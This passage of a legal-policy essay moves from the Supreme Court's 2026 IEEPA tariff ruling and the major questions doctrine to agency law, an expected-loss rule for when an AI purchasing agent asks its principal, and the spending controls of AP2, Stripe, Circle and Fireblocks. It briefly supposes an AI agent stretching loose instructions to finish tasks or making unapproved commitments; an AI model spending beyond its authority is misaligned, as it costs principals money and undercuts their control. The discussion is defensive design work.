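Roberts applied the major questions doctrine in a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He noted that no President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in nearly fifty years. He added that when Congress delegated tariff powers in other laws, it used words such as "duty" and set limits. One law, for instance, allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days. Roberts turned to the economic stakes after making these points.

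| Justices | Was the action major? | Did IEEPA authorize tariffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Yes | No, because the authorization was not clear |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | They did not rely on the doctrine | No, on an ordinary reading |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Yes, clearly |

In *What Makes a Question “Major”?*, Lim (2026) argues that the justices apply the doctrine inconsistently because they do not agree on its purpose. She also worries that what counts as "clear" will depend on each justice's judgment. The six justices who considered whether the tariffs were major did not have similar difficulty with size.

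### What the trillions measured

In its own brief, the government cited projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion and that trade agreements reached because of them could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts wrote that these stakes "dwarf" those of earlier cases. For comparison, he listed the $430 billion of student debt, the nearly $50 billion in the eviction case and the "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

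In the other cases, the government had a reason to play down the cost of its action. In the tariff case, it had a reason to choose high figures because it wanted to show how much the country would lose if the tariffs ended. The challengers had little to gain from arguing for lower figures, since a larger sum helped their case under the doctrine.

The two projections measure different things. Deficit reduction comes mostly from tariffs, which transfer money from importers to the Treasury. The $15 trillion is the possible value of promises by foreign governments rather than tariff payments, and it equals about half of annual American output.

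Roberts cited the $4 trillion without giving a period. The figure matches a projection that the Congressional Budget Office published in August 2025, which covered eleven years and included tariffs that the President had raised under other laws. The office lowered its projection to $3 trillion in November, three months before the ruling.

His choice of figures also makes the gap look wider. For *West Virginia* he used the billions in compliance costs but left out the trillion dollars of lost output he had cited in that case. The $4 trillion is about nine times the student debt, but spread evenly over eleven years it is about $360 billion a year, so the tariffs would exceed the loan program's total only in their second year. The $200 billion already collected is less than half that total.

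None of this would change the conclusion that the tariffs were economically significant, because even the money already collected was four times the figure in the eviction case. But whether they dwarfed the loan program depends on forecasts that no one tested in court.

The government also argued that the size of the stakes supported its side, because courts should read a statute broadly when Congress wrote it to deal with "the most major of major questions", such as foreign threats and national emergencies. This argument has some force, since a law about emergencies must allow some very large actions. Roberts answered that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine", and that a law may deal with major problems without granting every major power its words could cover.

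### Why a one-dollar tariff would also have failed

Kavanaugh's dissent contains the best argument against using money as evidence in this case. IEEPA lets the President impose quotas or even ban all imports from a country, and he noted that neither the challengers nor the Court disputed this. The United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024. The President could apparently have stopped all of those imports, but under the Court's ruling he could not impose a tariff of even $1. If Congress had plainly granted the more drastic power, Kavanaugh saw no reason to doubt that it had also granted the milder one.

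Roberts replied that tariffs differ in kind from the other powers because they raise revenue. An embargo may do more economic damage, but it gives the President no money. Congress might well let him stop trade in an emergency while keeping control of taxation. This is a good answer to Kavanaugh, but it relies on the type of power, not the amount of money, so it would apply equally to a tariff that raised a few thousand dollars.

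The other justices also wrote little about the trillions. Kagan gave no estimate of the tariffs' economic effect. She was concerned that the President claimed he could set any rate for any length of time on his own authority, which would make the limits in other tariff laws pointless. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on congressional reports describing IEEPA and the law it grew out of as ways to control or freeze foreign property. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined Kavanaugh's dissent, added that Congress may delegate power over foreign trade, however much money is involved, because importing is a privilege.

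Gorsuch wrote at length about the size of the power, quoting an English judge, Lord Camden, who said in 1765 that the law should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". This suggests that larger claims of power need clearer words, with no fixed threshold. Gorsuch also discussed an 1857 case about the town of Cahaba, Alabama, which had charged $1,000 for a liquor license. The town's charter allowed it to grant licenses, but the court held that so high a price amounted to a ban on selling liquor, and the charter did not expressly permit a ban. The sum would be trivial to a national government, but it was extraordinary in Cahaba because of its effect on the people who had to pay it.

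Gorsuch similarly objected to the tariffs more because the President's claimed power had no limit than because of any projection of what the existing tariffs would raise. He pointed out that the President, on his own reading, could set a tariff at 1 percent or 1,000,000 percent and change his mind at any time for nearly any reason.

### Whether the doctrine changed the result

Law professor Ronald Levin argues in an essay in The Regulatory Review that the major questions doctrine did not affect the outcome. Kagan reached the same result without it, for essentially the same reasons as Roberts. Levin sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that he would have decided differently without the doctrine, and says the same of Gorsuch. He also thinks Barrett's support for the doctrine has become "nominal at best", since she now describes it as ordinary interpretation. He concludes that the doctrine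 may matter less in future than people had expected.

Kavanaugh gave the best reply. He was confident that a majority of the Court would have upheld the tariffs in an ordinary case. He observed that only Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson claimed that the ordinary meaning of "regulate . . . importation" excludes tariffs, while the other three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

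The votes make Kavanaugh's claim hard to defend. Barrett wrote that the most natural reading of IEEPA does not include tariffs, so four justices were against the President on something close to an ordinary reading. For Kavanaugh to be right, both Roberts and Gorsuch would have had to join the three dissenters.

Gorsuch might have done so, contrary to what Levin says. He wrote that tariffs fit the word "regulate" because they set rules that control imports. He also wrote that the Court could stop at the lack of clear authorization only because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress. But he made the first point while accusing Kagan of inconsistency, so it may not have been his own final view of the text.

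That leaves Roberts, who wrote in a part of the opinion that six justices joined that the words "regulate" and "importation" cannot support the President's reading of them. He also said flatly that the power to regulate importation does not include tariffs. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's commentary from the day of the ruling, reports that six justices agreed that the text does not permit tariffs. Levin is therefore probably right about the outcome, although no one can be certain how Roberts would have voted without the doctrine.

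Levin's prediction that the doctrine will fade is less convincing. Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes that a majority of the Court has reconfirmed its willingness to use the doctrine. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented from its application to tariffs but still defend it in domestic cases. Even if the doctrine was unnecessary in a case with strong textual arguments, it could still decide one where the text favors the agency. Amar and Mazzone (2026), in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*, suggest that the justices' exchange over the doctrine may be the most lasting part of the ruling.

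The doctrine's reach in foreign affairs is also unclear. Kavanaugh would not apply it there. Gorsuch would take account of the President's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces, but peacetime tariffs are not among them. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr concluded in October 2026 that the divided opinions leave the question unsettled. The abstract of her essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026).

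The President has since reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and challengers have sued over those too. Kavanaugh had predicted that such statutes might justify most or all of the original tariffs, perhaps with some extra procedural steps. Several of these statutes expressly mention duties and limit their rate or duration. A tariff under one of them could raise as much money as one under IEEPA, but its size would be a much weaker objection because Congress has plainly authorized duties. The challengers would do better to argue that the President has exceeded the statute's limits or skipped a required step.

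## Reading spending authority out of a general instruction

In her concurrence in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the case that ended the student loan cancellation, Justice Barrett explained the major questions doctrine by comparing Congress to a grocer and to a parent. She was answering critics who said the doctrine makes judges depart from a statute's best reading. She argued that people often understand a general instruction more narrowly than its literal words, and that judges should read statutes the same way. Her examples are closer to an AI agent's position than the cases about pollution or tariffs are, because they involve one person spending another's money.

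### The clerk and the babysitter

In the first example in her Supreme Court concurrence, Barrett describes a grocer who tells a clerk to "go to the orchard and buy apples for the store". The instruction sets no limit, and the clerk buys 1,000 apples for a shop that usually keeps 200. Barrett wrote that the grocer would have spoken more directly if she had wanted such an unusual purchase.

Barrett measures the apple purchase only against the shop's usual stock and gives no price. If apples cost 50 cents each, the clerk would spend $500 instead of the usual $100, while a supermarket chain could spend $500 on apples without anyone noticing. But a ratio can't be the whole test, because a customer who usually buys one apple and comes home with five has also bought five times the usual amount, and nobody would mind. A clerk who doesn't know what the shop normally buys also can't apply a ratio.

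In the second example, a parent leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives them to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought it "highly doubtful" that this was a reasonable understanding of the instruction. She would expect the instruction to cover a trip to the local ice cream parlor or movie theater.

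She then listed facts that could change the answer. The parent might have left park tickets on the counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or mentioned a $2,000 budget for the weekend's entertainment. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandparent.

The $2,000 is the only sum of money in either example, and it widens the babysitter's authority. In the court cases, a large sum counted against the agency because Congress had not mentioned it. A large sum that the principal names in advance works as permission, but only for a particular purpose, so the babysitter could not spend the $2,000 on a new television for the house.

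Barrett also imagined one parent leaving the children with the other. She would view the same trip differently then, even though the hotel would cost just as much, because the parents share authority over the children. A high price therefore suggests a lack of authority only when one person is in charge and the other acts on instructions.

### What an agent may reasonably believe

Barrett took her legal rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on agents, who act on behalf of others, and principals, the people they act for. Under section 2.02(1), an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, "as the agent reasonably understands" them. According to a comment to the section, this depends on context, including the parties' earlier dealings, the customs of the trade, and the principal's business or personal situation. The passages Barrett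 quoted don't mention any amount of money.

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent must reasonably believe, when taking the action, that the principal wishes it. A purchase that turns out badly may therefore still have been authorized.

Courts have long been stricter about acts with serious consequences for the principal. Justice Gorsuch collected some of the older cases in his Supreme Court concurrence on the tariffs:

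- In an English case from 1827, a man had authorized an agent to act "generally for him" and to do whatever he could have done in person. The court held that the agent still could not accept certain debts on his behalf.
- An English court held in 1841 that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit to keep it running, even in a sudden emergency.
- A Missouri court held in 1870 that someone with power to sell casks of whiskey could not also promise to protect the buyer if the authorities later seized them.

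These decisions depended more on the kind of act than on the amount. The mine manager lost because borrowing was not a usual part of running a mine and the owner had not expressly allowed it. On that reasoning, a small loan would have failed too. All three agents also exposed their principals to liabilities that went beyond the task. An AI agent that signs a two-year server contract to keep a website online resembles the mine manager more than the clerk, because the contract commits the principal to future payments, even though the first month's bill might look ordinary.

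Gorsuch thinks Barrett's babysitter example supports his own view of the doctrine. He reasons that the parent's words cover the trip, since rollercoasters and hotels are fun. In his view, the babysitter is in the wrong only because people already accept a rule that anyone acting on another person's authority needs clear permission for something extraordinary. He doubts the answer would be the same on a kibbutz, where a community raises its children together.

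Barrett replied that she had never claimed common sense alone explains the cases. She counted legal conventions and the Constitution as part of the context too, and she accepted that the old private cases support such a convention. The justices still disagree about how clear a statute has to be, but that matters less to someone writing rules for an AI agent, because both would want more than a general instruction before an agent does something far out of the ordinary.

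### How ordinary people read the babysitter's instruction

Gorsuch also complained that Barrett had offered no evidence about what people expect when they read a delegation from Congress. By then, researchers had tested her babysitter example, and most of the results contradicted her.

For *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), Tobia, Walters and Slocum recruited about 500 Americans online and analyzed the answers of the 475 who passed attention checks. Each participant read that a parent had hired a babysitter for the weekend, handed over a credit card and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." The story continued in one of five ways, chosen at random. Participants said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 445 new participants.

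| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction: first study | Repeat study | Average reasonableness: first study | Repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the children pizza and ice cream and rented a movie to watch together | 0% | 0% | 6.84 | 6.87 |
| Played card games with them and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 | 6.23 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 | 4.41 |
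| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 | 3.00 |
| Rented a movie that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 | 3.21 |

More than nine in ten participants thought the amusement park trip followed the instruction, and most said the same of the alligator. They objected most to the babysitter's own movie, which was probably the cheapest purchase. In judging violations, they evidently cared more about who benefited than about how much the babysitter spent. However, none of the stories gave a price, so the experiment can't show how reactions to a $300 bill and a $3,000 bill would compare.

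The wording may also have encouraged literal answers. In Barrett's example, the parent hands over the card and asks for the children to have fun, while the parent in the experiment says to *use* the card. That is probably why so many participants thought a weekend of free card games broke the instruction. Tobia and colleagues found that answers about violation correlated more strongly with answers about the instruction's literal meaning (0.67) than with answers about its purpose (0.49). They take this as a sign that ordinary people lean toward the text, which complicates the argument of judges who defend the doctrine as ordinary reading.

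Defenders of the doctrine had objected to an early draft. Josh Blackman argued on The Volokh Conspiracy that a road trip with a hotel stay would need express authorization, though a regular nanny might have more latitude than an occasional babysitter. He and another law professor, Ilan Wurman, suggested that parents might answer differently from the general public. Wurman also thought that asking about a "violation" invited a literal answer, and that the researchers should ask what the instruction authorized or how an ordinary reader would understand it.

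The repeat study tested these objections. Only 7 percent of parents said the amusement park trip violated the instruction. That figure comes from roughly 34 parents, since 38 percent of the 445 participants had children and only about a fifth of those would have read the amusement park story. Even a sample that small makes it very unlikely that most parents would call the trip a violation.

Changing the question had a larger effect. When the researchers asked whether the instruction authorized the trip, 85 percent said yes, but only 57 percent did when the question was whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. Tobia and colleagues point out that 57 percent is still a majority, but with about 90 people answering, it is hard to distinguish statistically from an even split.

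The 57 percent is the most useful of these figures for an AI agent because it comes from the question closest to the Restatement's test of reasonable understanding. If roughly four in ten people think an ordinary reader would not read an instruction as allowing a trip, an agent that books the trip without asking takes a real risk. The principal might agree that the agent broke no rule and still be angry about the bill.

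A second experiment by the same researchers tested whether high stakes make a text less clear, as Wurman had argued in defense of the doctrine. It used a story from philosophy in which a man named Bob goes to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit money and sees long lines. He decides to come back on Saturday because the bank was open when he went on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In one version, little depends on the deposit. In the other, an important check will bounce if the money is not in the account by Monday.

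The analysis covered 469 participants. When the stakes were low, 95 percent said Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 86 percent when the stakes were high. Participants then read one of four versions of the bank's policy, ranging from "The bank is open on Saturdays" to "The bank is open during regular business hours". The stakes had no detectable effect on whether they found the policy clear. The repeat study asked whether the policy was clear *to Bob*. When the stakes were high, 61 percent called the vaguest version unclear, compared with 59 percent when they were low.

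These results count against the claim that words become less clear as more money depends on them, but they are less of a problem for a rule about asking first. The researchers asked what Bob knew and what the policy meant, not what he should do. If the important check depends on the deposit, Bob has a good reason to join the line on Friday even though the policy's meaning hasn't changed. Similarly, a high price can be a reason for an AI agent to ask its principal first without changing what the instruction means.

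### From government agencies to AI agents

An AI agent, like a government agency, has to decide whether general instructions cover something they do not mention, and both may be inclined to read them broadly. Gorsuch warned that people with delegated power tend to exploit loose language for their own benefit. An AI agent could do the same without wanting power, because training that rewards it for finishing tasks could push it toward whatever reading lets it finish.

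Judges usually decide after an agency has acted or announced its plans, and they have briefs from both sides, competing cost estimates and months to think. An AI agent has to decide before it pays, often within seconds, and nobody is there to argue that its estimate is too low. The Restatement suits an AI agent better than the major questions doctrine does, because its test is what an agent could reasonably believe when it acts.

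Asking a user for authority is also much easier than asking Congress. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no power to regulate tobacco, Congress took nine years to grant it. A judge who rejects an agency's reading of a statute may therefore end a policy for good, which is one reason to be careful about rejecting it. A user can often approve a purchase with one message, though the delay may still matter if the user is asleep and the website is down.

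A judge has to decide whether the statute authorizes the action, even when the arguments are almost evenly balanced. An AI agent that thinks a purchase is probably authorized can still ask the principal, because a wrong guess could do far more harm than a short interruption. It can therefore ask about sums much too small to show that the principal withheld permission.

An AI agent may also have its user's stated budget, bank balance and years of receipts, whereas judges have to infer the habits of Congress from statutes passed over many decades by different legislators. Under the Restatement's comment, an agent should consider facts like these. They matter because a $500 purchase may be trivial for one user and a month's food for another. But the agent can use them only if the user has given it access, and a new user has no history with it. Past spending can also mislead the agent, since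 a grocer who normally keeps 200 apples may want 1,000 in the week of a harvest festival.

Gorsuch gave another reason to treat private agents differently. A private principal can withdraw an agent's authority to keep it from overstepping again. Congress usually can't, because a President who has gained a power can veto the bill that would take it back. This supports a stricter rule for the executive than for an AI agent whose user can switch it off. But withdrawing authority does not recover money already spent, and an AI agent may complete many purchases before anyone looks at the account.

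The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person consents to act for another. An AI system is not legally a person, so the Restatement does not settle what an AI agent may do, but a developer can still use its test for interpreting instructions.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec covers instructions that leave out details, especially when a model works as an agent. The company expects the model to fill in those details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The Spec also lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025).

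The server contract would be a side effect in this sense, since the manager asked only for the website to stay online. But neither statement gives a sum at which the model should stop and ask. Like the Restatement, OpenAI relies on a general standard, which can suit both a student and a large company in a way no single figure would. But this leaves the model to judge each purchase, so a user can't easily predict which ones it will make without asking.

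Instructions can still set a spending threshold for the model. The Spec's "Chain of Command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, the developer and the user conflict. A company that builds a shopping assistant could therefore tell it to get approval for purchases above a certain price, and a user could ask for a lower limit.

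## Setting the sum at which an AI agent must ask

A company could require its shopping assistant to get approval for any purchase above a round sum such as $200. That rule is easy to write, but it applies equally to a returnable order from the usual supplier and a non-refundable ticket for an unplanned trip. The company can do better by estimating how much it would lose on an unwanted purchase, how likely the purchase is to be unwanted, and what it costs to ask.

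### Counting the commitment, less what can come back

The AI agent should first add up everything the purchase commits the principal to pay. A software plan at $60 a month for a fixed 24 months costs $1,440, although only $60 is charged on the first day. The total should also include delivery, taxes, setup fees and any automatic renewal the principal is likely to miss. If the price depends on use, as with many cloud computing services, the agent needs a maximum price from the seller or an estimate near the top of the plausible range.

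It should then subtract what the principal could get back after objecting. A $900 flight with a $50 cancellation fee puts only $50 at risk. A refund counts only if the principal could actually get it. The right to cancel within 24 hours is little use to a manager who looks at receipts on Fridays. Store credit is also worth less than cash to someone who didn't want to shop there.

The method of payment also matters. A cardholder can often dispute a charge through the bank, but payments on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, are usually final. Fireblocks, a company that holds digital assets for businesses, warns its customers that nobody can reverse the blockchain transfers their AI agents authorize. An AI agent paying by blockchain should treat the whole price as lost unless the seller has promised a refund.

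In the court cases, a transfer could be significant even if the country as a whole lost almost nothing. An AI agent is concerned more narrowly with what its own principal would lose. Moving $5,000 between two of the principal's accounts puts very little at risk if the agent can move it back the same day.

### The asking rule

Let *q* be the probability that the principal would approve a purchase, *B* its value to a principal who wants it, *L* the unrecoverable loss if the principal would not approve it, and *c* the cost of asking.

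If the AI agent buys without asking, the principal gains *B* with probability *q* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*. The average result is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*. If the AI agent asks, the principal approves the purchase only when it is wanted, and the average result is *qB* − *c*. Since *qB* appears in both, asking is better when

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the expected loss. Dividing both sides by 1 − *q* gives the threshold, so the AI agent should ask whenever the unrecoverable loss is more than *c* / (1 − *q*).

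Suppose that asking costs $4, which is four minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour.

| Chance that the principal would approve | Unrecoverable loss above which to ask |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | $20 |
| 0.98 | $200 |
| 0.995 | $800 |

No single sum suits all three rows. With a fixed limit of $200, the AI agent could make doubtful purchases (*q* = 0.80) without asking, at an expected loss of up to $40, ten times the cost of a question. It would also interrupt the manager about near-certain purchases (*q* = 0.995) that put $300 or $700 at risk, although the expected loss is only $1.50 or $3.50.

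The threshold can be very low. In the babysitter survey, 57% of people thought an ordinary reader would allow the amusement park trip. If that were the chance of approval, the babysitter should call before risking more than about $9.

### What the rule assumes

The rule depends heavily on *q*, which is hard to estimate near 1. An AI agent can begin with the principal's past answers about similar purchases. In 200 answers, it should expect about four refusals if *q* is 0.98 and one if *q* is 0.995. Chance could easily hide that difference, yet the threshold is four times higher when *q* is 0.995.

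A cautious AI agent would therefore use a low estimate of *q*. If the principal has approved all of the last 100 similar purchases, a standard statistical shortcut puts the refusal rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Using 0.97 for *q* gives a threshold of about $133. This works only if the new purchase resembles the old ones and the principal was paying attention when approving them.

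The rule also leaves out the option of neither buying nor asking. Suppose an AI agent is 95 percent sure that its principal doesn't want a $3 app. The expected loss is $2.85, less than the $4 cost of a question, so under the rule alone it would buy the app. The AI agent should apply the rule only to purchases that it already reasonably believes the principal wants, which is the test in the Restatement of Agency. That test excludes anything the principal has forbidden, however low the price.

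Asking can also cause a delay. If waiting for an answer would cost the principal *D* on a wanted purchase, the AI agent should ask when (1 − *q*) × *L* is more than *c* + *qD*. Suppose a company's website is down, which costs it $50 an hour, and the manager can't reply for two hours, so *D* is $100. With *q* at 0.9, the right side rises from $4 to $94, and the threshold from $40 to $940.

The formula is sensible, but it is not a legal rule, and an emergency did not excuse the mine manager who borrowed on the owner's credit. A company may likewise want to require approval for acts such as borrowing, guaranteeing someone else's debt or signing a long contract, whatever the formula gives. It can reduce losses from delay by naming a second person to approve urgent requests.

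The formula undervalues questions asked early in a working relationship, because an answer about the first order from a new supplier may settle the next fifty orders as well. It also treats every dollar alike. A $500 loss that one principal would not notice may cause another to miss a rent payment, so an AI agent working for the second should count the loss as more than $500.

### Four choices for an office assistant

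Suppose an AI agent buys things for a small office, and a question to the manager costs $4.

| Purchase | First payment | Unrecoverable loss | Chance of approval | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual supplies, half the price recoverable | $180 | $90 | 0.99 | $0.90 | Proceed |
| Flight with a $50 cancellation fee | $900 | $50 | 0.9 | $5 | Ask |
| The same flight, non-refundable | $900 | $900 | 0.9 | $90 | Ask |
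| Software plan fixed for 24 months | $60 | $1,440 | 0.9 | $144 | Ask |

The software plan has the smallest first payment but the largest expected loss, 160 times that of the supplies. A $100 limit on the first payment would hold up the routine $180 order for supplies and let the two-year software contract through.

The refundable flight is a close call. At a 92 percent chance of approval, the expected loss would be exactly $4, so a little more evidence could change the decision. If the AI agent found a client meeting in the destination city on the manager's calendar, it might raise its estimate to 97 percent. The expected loss would then be $1.50, and the agent could book the flight.

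The same evidence would not justify buying the non-refundable ticket or signing up for the software plan without asking. Even if the AI agent is 97 percent sure of approval, the expected loss is $27 on the ticket and about $43 on the plan. The agent would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure for the ticket and more than 99.7 percent sure for the plan. Few AI agents will have enough history with a principal to justify that much confidence.

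An AI agent can often reduce the loss instead of asking. It might choose a refundable fare, hold a seat without paying, or take the software month by month. The more flexible option usually costs extra, which is worth paying only if it is less than the $4 cost of asking. If the airline charges $30 more for a refundable ticket, the AI agent should ask.

### Limits per purchase, per period and against normal spending

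The asking rule relies on the AI agent's own estimate of *q*, and an agent that has misread its instructions may be very confident but wrong. A company therefore also needs spending caps that do not depend on this estimate, one for each purchase and one for each day, week or month.

A cap on each purchase limits the loss from one large mistake, but not the total loss from a small mistake that the AI agent repeats. Suppose the agent buys a $15 market report every day and estimates a 0.9 chance that the manager would approve. The expected loss on each report is $1.50, so under the rule the agent buys without asking. This would be right if the manager judged each report separately, because thirty questions would cost $120 and prevent only $45 of expected losses.

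But the manager probably wants either all of the daily reports or none of them, so one $4 question would settle the matter for the month. The AI agent should treat the thirty reports as a single commitment of $450, with an expected loss of $45, and ask before buying the first. A monthly cap is a backup for cases where the agent fails to see that purchases are connected, or has split a purchase to stay under a limit.

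Both caps should reflect what the principal normally spends, as in Barrett's apple example. If an office spends about $1,200 a month on supplies, in orders of up to $250, it might set a cap of $400 an order and $1,500 a month. That leaves some room for an unusually busy month.

The multiples are a matter of judgment, but the office can test them on last year's records. It can count how many purchases each cap would have stopped, and how many of those the manager was happy with. If the manager was happy with nearly all of them, the cap is too low. The office should repeat the check every year or so, because a fixed sum gradually becomes outdated, as the $100 million line for federal rules did.

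A company that spends a hundred times as much could multiply both caps by a hundred. It should still apply the asking rule below them, because a four-minute question costs about the same at a large company as at a small one. A $30,000 supply order may be ordinary for such a company, but if the goods are nonreturnable and there is a 2 percent chance that the order is unwanted, the expected loss is $600.

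A new principal has no spending history, so the AI agent must rely on a stated budget or a low default. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, limits an AI agent's wallet to 100 USDC (about $100) a month by default. This is bound to be too low for many businesses, but the owner will notice and raise it, whereas they might not notice a limit that was too high until the money was gone.

### What a request for sign-off should show

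A request for sign-off should let the principal see the loss that the AI agent is worried about. "Approve $60 payment?" is accurate for the software plan, but it hides the reason for asking. A useful request would give:

- the whole commitment, which is $60 a month for 24 months, or $1,440
- how much the principal could recover, and until when
- who receives the money and what the principal gets for it
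- the instruction that the AI agent believes the purchase serves
- how the purchase compares with the principal's usual spending
- when the offer ends, and what the AI agent will do if nobody replies.

If nobody replies, the AI agent should normally not buy. An approval should cover only the terms the principal saw, so the agent should ask again if the price or the length of the contract changes. Each request should fit on a phone screen, because a principal who receives long requests may start approving them without reading them.

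### The limits that payment systems offered in 2026

Several companies have built spending caps into the payment systems that AI agents use. None of these caps involves an estimate of whether the principal would approve the payment.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in, is continuing work on it. Under the protocol, a user can either approve a finished purchase or set conditions in advance and let the agent buy in their absence. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000.

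Before the user leaves, the AI agent must repeat back what it thinks it is supposed to buy, and the user must confirm it, for instance with a fingerprint. A merchant that is unsure whether it can supply what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm. Such confirmation usefully supplements a price limit, because a limit of $1,000 does not settle what counts as "near the main stage".

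A mandate is a signed digital record of the user's conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines an "amount range", which caps one payment, and a "budget", which caps the total of repeated payments. Another setting controls how often the AI agent may pay, such as once a month and at most twelve times. The verifier adds each new payment to the earlier ones under the same mandate and refuses it if the total exceeds the budget.

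The budget counts money already spent, not money the principal has promised to pay later. The first $60 payment for the two-year software plan would therefore fall within a $100 amount range and use only $60 of the budget. The cap could stop later payments once the budget ran out, but the principal might still owe them to the seller.

The documentation's examples could easily lead someone to set the wrong cap. The definition of the amount range requires a whole number of cents, and one long example correctly uses 20,000 for a cap of $200. But the short example next to the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote 20,000 to mean cents and another's read it as dollars, the cap would be a hundred times too high.

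AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires parties other than the AI agent to check the limits, because it treats the agent as a potential attacker and does not rely on it to respect the user's cap. The merchant checks that the goods match the user's conditions. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks the payment limits, as does the card network if there is one. They must all run these checks with deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that follows fixed steps, even if they use a language model for other work.

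The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed, has a simpler limit. Its *Delegate payment* page describes a token that stands in for the customer's card. Each token has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and works only for one merchant and one checkout. For now each token can be used only once, so the protocol has no cap on total spending. Ten tokens of $50 each would permit $500 in purchases, and the total would have to be tracked outside the protocol.

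The payment company that issues the token can best enforce the maximum. Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* (2026) describes one version of this arrangement. Adyen stores the card details and gives the AI agent a token. The agent passes the token to the merchant, who charges it through Adyen.

Stripe also sells controls to businesses whose staff or AI agents handle money in a Stripe account. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator can require approval for refunds above a chosen amount, for anything an AI agent attempts, or when there are too many requests in a given period. The last condition would catch a burst of small refunds that an amount limit would miss. Stripe pauses the action until a reviewer approves it, or blocks it if the administrator prefers.

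By default, Stripe applies approval rules to six kinds of action by AI agents, including refunds, payouts and currency conversions. These rules are based on the kind of action, much as the old agency cases depended on whether an agent had borrowed or made a guarantee. Administrators can add a condition based on amount or delete the default rules.

The reviewer must be someone other than the requester, and the AI agent can attach a reason to its request. Stripe carries out approved actions automatically, and requests expire after 14 days. That is a long time for a purchase with a changing price, though the delay matters less for a refund.

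An owner who sets custom limits with Circle must set per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly limits. Circle rejects any request that exceeds one of them, and the owner must confirm any change to them with a code sent by email. Circle also comes closest to counting whole commitments. On a blockchain, a wallet can let another party withdraw up to a certain amount later, and Circle counts that full amount against the limits when the wallet gives permission.

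Circle checks only requests that go through its own service. Anyone who was given permission to withdraw money from a wallet before the owner set a limit can still do so elsewhere without any check. An owner who adds a limit to an existing wallet should therefore find and cancel any old permissions.

Fireblocks tells customers that its AI payment agent has no spending limit of its own and will pay whatever a merchant quotes if the account has enough money. Fireblocks enforces separate spending rules when the agent submits a payment for signing. A company can cap each payment and the hourly or daily total, restrict who may receive money, and require a human to approve payments above a threshold. These rules still apply if someone takes over the computer that runs the agent.

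Fireblocks also recommends keeping little money in each AI agent's account and topping it up on a schedule. The balance then serves as a final cap on spending, even if the rules contain a mistake. Fireblocks also advises requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so that nobody can quietly raise a limit.

| System | Cap on one payment | Cap on the total | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
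| AP2 | Amount range | Budget for repeated payments | Credential provider and any card network |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Maximum for each token | None | Payment company that issues the token |
| Stripe | Optional amount that triggers approval or a block | None in dollars; optional trigger for too many requests | Stripe |
| Circle | Cap per transaction | Daily, weekly and monthly caps | Circle, for requests it handles |
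| Fireblocks | Cap per payment; human approval above a threshold | Hourly or daily cap; account balance | Fireblocks |

All five systems measure a payment, not the loss if the payment was a mistake, so they would treat the refundable and non-refundable flights the same way. A company therefore needs the AI agent to apply the asking rule to each purchase and the payment system to stop the agent if it gets the rule badly wrong.

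The payments company Dakota partly accounts for future commitments. When it reports an AI agent's remaining budget, it subtracts payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet made, each from the budget for the period in which it falls due. A payment due next month therefore reduces next month's budget. This would prevent overspending in any one month. But if the agent scheduled all 24 payments for the software plan, only $60 would count against each month's cap, not the full $1,440 commitment.

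### Europe's exemption for small payments

European Union law already uses sums of money to decide when someone paying online has to stop and confirm. Banks and other payment providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two separate things, such as a password and the customer's phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets them skip this check for a remote payment of no more than €30, if the payment also satisfies one of two cumulative limits:

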